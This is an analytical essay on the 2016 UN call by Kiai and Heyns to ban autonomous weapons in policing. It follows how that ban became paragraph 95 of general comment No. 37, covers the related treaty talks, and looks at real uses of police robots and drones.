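Heyns gave a better reply in the same article. He argued that a weapon may be lawful in one case and still deserve a ban, as with landmines, because people are so likely to misuse it elsewhere. A remark he had quoted in 2013, that robots do not question their commanders, strengthens this argument for policing. Officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that wants to suppress protest would value a weapon that never refuses. Making the weapon better at judging targets would not remove that danger if the government chose the targets.

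### Is dignity a good enough reason?

The dignity argument matters most if machines become good at using force lawfully. A chapter of a Leiden University thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, accepts that they might obey the rules of war but still rejects, on grounds of dignity, letting them decide between conflicting values. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, makes a similar distinction between concern about the consequences of machine error and the belief that delegating lethal judgement is improper in itself.

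Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, surveyed the dispute over whether autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Proponents of the dignity argument say that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that its target cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. The critic Dieter Birnbacher objected to inflated uses of the word "dignity" and did not accept that autonomous weapons demean civilians, except through the mental suffering they cause, which other weapons cause too. Ariadna Pop, another critic, found the argument too poorly explained and suggested leaving dignity out of the debate. Sharkey, who supports a ban, concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that it is wiser not to rely on dignity alone.

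That advice suits the police ban well. A rubber bullet from an officer can humiliate a striker as much as one from a robot, so dignity alone does not clearly distinguish the two. The duty to judge each person individually does distinguish them, at least while machines judge badly. The risk of misuse would remain even if machines judged well. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, still lists gaps in accountability among the main issues.

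### How much control is meaningful?

Kiai and Heyns called for a ban on autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control", but they did not define the term. A year later Heyns conceded there was "still great uncertainty about what the concept entails". He thought closeness in time and place mattered, and that the weapon must remain a tool in human hands. But he also thought it might be enough to program a robot and keep the power to override it, provided that the override was real and events did not move too fast to use it. That would allow much that paragraph 56 excludes.

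*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), on military robots, argues that armed forces want autonomous systems because such systems can act without supervision, so it seems paradoxical to buy them and then limit them to keep a person in control. The paper proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Heyns suggested in 2017 that meaningful human control should guide the use of AI in general, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) aligns its call for "responsible human oversight" with his position.

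For policing, the paradox is less troublesome, because officers are supposed to assess each person before using force, and a weapon that skips this step has little lawful use. The vagueness is a bigger problem, since a government could call almost any supervision "meaningful". Paragraph 56 provides a better test, which is whether an officer personally released the force. An investigator can usually find that out.

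## What have later standards and police practice made of it?

Heyns put the call for a ban on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council on 9 March 2016, when he and Kiai presented their recommendations. Thirty-nine delegations and nine civil society groups then spoke, but UN Geneva's summary records no comment on the ban from any of them. Switzerland came closest when it mentioned non-lethal weapons for protests that turn violent. Venezuela said its law barred firearms and toxic substances even against violent assemblies. The summary may omit a passing remark, but evidently nobody made the ban a main point. Two weeks later the Council also left it out of resolution 31/37.

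This does not amount to consent, because delegations had a whole report to respond to and spent their time on notification, organisers and privacy. Many of the same governments were also discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war. Its next meeting on the subject was a month away.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *UN rapporteurs call for ban*, published on the day of the presentation, quoted both of the main passages on autonomous weapons accurately and invited all states to respond. But it introduced them as "a call to ban fully autonomous weapons" without mentioning that the surrounding text is about policing. The campaign wanted a general ban, but the joint report supports one only on the most literal reading.

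### How the ban entered general comment No. 37

Heyns took the ban further after leaving his post as special rapporteur. He joined the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, and became rapporteur for the general comment it was preparing on the right of peaceful assembly. The rapporteur drafts the text and steers it through debate.

Paragraph 101 of Heyns's draft dealt with remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. It ruled out fully autonomous systems that could use "lethal or less-lethal force" on participants without human intervention. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) covers the discussion on 7 November 2019, when Heyns introduced a version with "meaningful" before "human intervention". Without that word, a police force might comply by having someone press a button whenever the system prompted them.

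Another member, Vasilka Sancin, proposed that such weapons "shall never" be used, in place of "should never", and Heyns agreed. So a colleague hardened the rule. A third member, Gentian Zyberi, was unsure which existing weapons belonged in the category at all. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment*, the experts agreed that these systems were not yet available but wanted the text to cover future ones. (Heyns had described an automatic tear gas system five years earlier, so they presumably did not count automatic devices as autonomous.)

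Heyns did not want to forbid armed drones. He thought they might be tolerable in a hostage situation, for example, though he reported strong opposition to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters. He conceded that the Committee was not well placed to give detailed guidance, but he wanted it at least to raise the question of who is responsible for a robot's mistake.

The Committee then consulted on the draft and received 122 submissions from states, academics, civil society and others. According to UN Geneva's *Second Reading of Draft General Comment on the Right of Peaceful Assembly*, one respondent warned that the general comment should not create additional legal obligations. The Committee began the second reading in March 2020 and had adopted six paragraphs when it suspended its session because of COVID-19. It finished in July.

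### What changed on the way

The ban is now in paragraph 95 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. Its wording is firmer than in the 2016 report, and its scope is narrower.

| | Kiai and Heyns, 2016 | Committee's draft, November 2019 | General comment, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | "should be prohibited" | "shall never be used" | "must never be used" |
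| Object of the ban | The weapons | Their use | Their use |
| Setting | No stated limit | Law enforcement during an assembly | Law enforcement during an assembly |
| Type of force | Not specified | Lethal or less-lethal | Lethal |
| What is missing | "meaningful human control" | "meaningful human intervention" | "meaningful human intervention" after deployment |

The Committee dropped "less-lethal" from the ban at some point after the November meeting, and the final text gives no reason. This narrows the ban considerably, because police mostly use tear gas and rubber bullets on crowds. If the automatic tear gas system on a ministry forecourt counts as autonomous, the 2019 draft would have banned its use at a demonstration outright. The final text bans it only if tear gas also counts as lethal force.

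The system would still be hard to defend under the general comment's other rules. Police must use the minimum force necessary and should, as far as possible, direct it only at people who are violent or threatening violence. They may use tear gas only as a last resort, after giving a verbal warning and time to leave. But a government could dispute how these rules apply in each case, which would be harder to do with an outright ban.

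Some less-lethal weapons may still fall under the ban. Elsewhere in the general comment, the Committee applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets as to firearms, because the bullets threaten life. A machine that fired them at marchers on its own would arguably be using lethal force.

The Committee also left out the stricter rule in paragraph 56 of the joint report, that officers must remain personally in control of the release of force. The Committee's paragraph 95 partly makes up for this by covering systems where lethal force "can be used" without meaningful human intervention. A gun that fires unless a supervisor cancels within ten seconds can fire without such intervention, so the Committee's ban arguably covers a weapon that Kiai and Heyns's recommendation might have missed.

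The Committee repeated the report's call for caution with remotely controlled weapons, adding as a reason that they may escalate tensions. It also wrote that the state is "fully responsible" for any such system it uses during an assembly. A state therefore cannot blame the equipment, but this wording does not specify which official should answer for a death.

### A "should" that became a "must"

Including the ban in a general comment gave it more legal weight, because general comments carry more authority with courts and governments than a special rapporteur's recommendations. The Committee wrote "must never", presenting the ban as something the treaty already requires.

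The support for that claim is thin. The ban's only footnote cites paragraph 67(f) of the joint report, which recommends that autonomous weapons "should" be prohibited, whereas the Committee says police "must" never use them. The Committee cites no treaty provision, judgment or state practice specifically on autonomous weapons. This gives some support to the respondent who worried about new obligations. The better defence of paragraph 95 is that, if a machine cannot judge each person individually, the ban follows from necessity and proportionality, which bind states. The Committee does not make that argument explicitly.

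Heyns also wrote or co-wrote both paragraph 95 and the report it cites. The footnote proves where the rule came from but does not independently confirm that the rule is right. Anyone counting UN documents against autonomous weapons in policing should treat his own reports, the joint report and paragraph 95 as one line of thought. The Committee's members did examine the paragraph, strengthen its verb and later narrow its scope, and they could have removed it. Their agreement therefore carries some weight, and the wording they cut is evidence that they did not simply defer to him.

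### The rules on protest

The general comment cites the joint report in at least 13 footnotes, one of which concerns weapons. The others support, among other things, the presumption that an assembly is peaceful, contingency plans for unannounced marches, and the right to film the police. The Committee quoted Kiai and Heyns's "serious and sustained" test for dispersing a disruptive but peaceful assembly, and also cited them for the rule against fully automatic fire.

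It did not follow them everywhere:

- **Notice.** Kiai and Heyns opposed fining or imprisoning organisers who fail to notify the authorities. The Committee opposes criminal charges but leaves room for administrative sanctions if the authorities can justify them. It sets no number of hours for the notice period.
- **Organisers.** The joint report rejects liability for what other people do. The Committee allows it in exceptional circumstances, where evidence shows that the organisers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm.
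- **Blanket bans.** For Kiai and Heyns these always fail. The Committee calls them "presumptively disproportionate", so a government may at least try to justify one.
- **Firearms.** The Committee went back to the older UN threshold of death or serious injury, which is slightly looser than the joint report's.

The exception for organisers improves on the original report because it covers organisers who expect violence and do nothing. The Committee took the exception from European guidelines on assembly, so the complaints from India and Russia in 2016 may have had nothing to do with it.

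The Committee holds, as Kiai and Heyns do, that one participant's violence must not count against the rest. This agreement does not by itself show that their report influenced the Committee, which cites two court judgments for the point. The European Court of Human Rights decided one of them, *Frumkin v. Russia*, on 5 January 2016, a month before the joint report, so the Court cannot have taken the point from Kiai and Heyns.

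The report's influence is harder to judge in a South African case. In *Mlungwana* (2018), the Constitutional Court struck down a law that made it a crime to convene a gathering without giving notice. Kiai and Heyns had recommended the same result, and the holder of Kiai's former mandate took part in the case as a friend of the court, so their position could have reached the judges that way. But the court decided the case under South Africa's own constitution, which strongly protects assembly, and might well have reached the same result without their recommendation.

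The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted guidelines on policing assemblies in 2017 that overlap with the joint report, for example in keeping soldiers away from protests. The Human Rights Committee relied on the African guidelines for that rule and for its statement that firearms are not an appropriate tool for policing assemblies. The joint report came first and could have influenced the guidelines, but the shared rule on soldiers does not prove that it did, since many police standards contain a similar one.

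### Did the UN convene the expert group?

Kiai and Heyns asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems. The closest response is the *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement*, which the High Commissioner's office published in 2020. Academics from Geneva and from Heyns's own university, Pretoria, led the drafting.

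The guidance meets the part of the request about less-lethal weapons. The Committee cites it in seven footnotes, on topics such as independent testing, reports after each use of force and the danger of tear gas in confined spaces. The Committee's paragraph on remotely controlled and autonomous weapons, however, cites only Kiai and Heyns.

In 2022 the Human Rights Council asked for a model protocol to help police protect human rights at peaceful protests. Clément Voule, who then held Kiai's former mandate, presented it in 2024 after working with the UN's human rights and crime offices. The protocol is better seen as a continuation of Kiai's work than as an outside body's adoption of it. But the Council's request suggests that it thought police needed something more usable than the existing standards.

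### Treaty talks about war

In April 2025 Human Rights Watch published a study of autonomous weapons under human rights law that covers policing as well as war. It argues that the weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, along with the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. It also explains that governments have paid little attention to police use of these weapons because they have mostly negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the usual framework is the law of war.

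That limitation comes from the Convention's scope clause, which, as amended in 2001, excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A protocol under the Convention could therefore ban a weapon in all armed conflicts without stopping police from buying it for crowd control.

Article 36 (2019), a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, objected that the guiding principles agreed there did not recognise human rights law, which is fundamental when weapons are used outside warfare. Article 36 (2025) found the latest draft text weak on systems that target people, including the human rights issues they raise.

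The talks moved faster in 2026. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject for the fourth year running. It had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

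The previous year's vote had been 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the concerns behind that text, which include an arms race, miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. These concerns are about international security and do not mention the police. The 2025 resolution also sent the work back to the Convention, which does not apply to riots. So the 163 votes are good evidence of support for rules on autonomous weapons in general, but not for the ban that Kiai and Heyns proposed.

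The Convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. The Convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Around 100 nations backed the move to regulate, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

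Even a binding agreement would not have covered an ordinary protest. States could negotiate a separate treaty with a wider scope through the General Assembly. Until they do, paragraph 95 is more directly relevant to police, although it is less binding than a treaty and applies only to assemblies.

### Police robots and drones in practice

On 7 July 2016, four months after Kiai and Heyns presented their recommendations, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas as a peaceful march against police shootings was ending. Officers cornered him in a college building and negotiated for hours, then sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated the explosive beside him. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone.

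Officers chose the target, drove the robot remotely and set off the charge, so the ban on autonomous weapons did not apply and the rule about personal control was met. Whether the killing was necessary is harder to judge, since lethal force requires an immediate threat and Johnson had been cornered for hours. The police chief, David Brown, said that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. This is a serious argument, because Johnson had already killed five people and was still armed. But a robot also lets police wait at less risk to themselves, and a bomb gives its target no last chance to surrender. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

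San Francisco's governing board voted in November 2022 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. It reversed itself a week later after a public outcry.

Drones that drop tear gas are closer to what Kiai and Heyns had in mind. Israeli forces used them against Palestinians protesting at the Gaza fence in 2018. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used them against farmers marching towards Delhi. People operated these drones too, so the relevant standard is "the greatest caution". Neither Kiai and Heyns nor the Committee says what that requires of an operator. It should at least mean checking that the crowd has heard a warning and has somewhere to go, which is difficult from the air.

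In 2022 the Israeli army installed remotely controlled turrets in the West Bank, in Hebron and at the Al-Aroub refugee camp. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. They come nearer to autonomy because software helps to track the target, but a soldier decides whether to fire. The Committee's 2019 draft would have forbidden letting the software make that decision during a protest. The general comment adopted in 2020 might not, because the turrets' ammunition is officially less-lethal.
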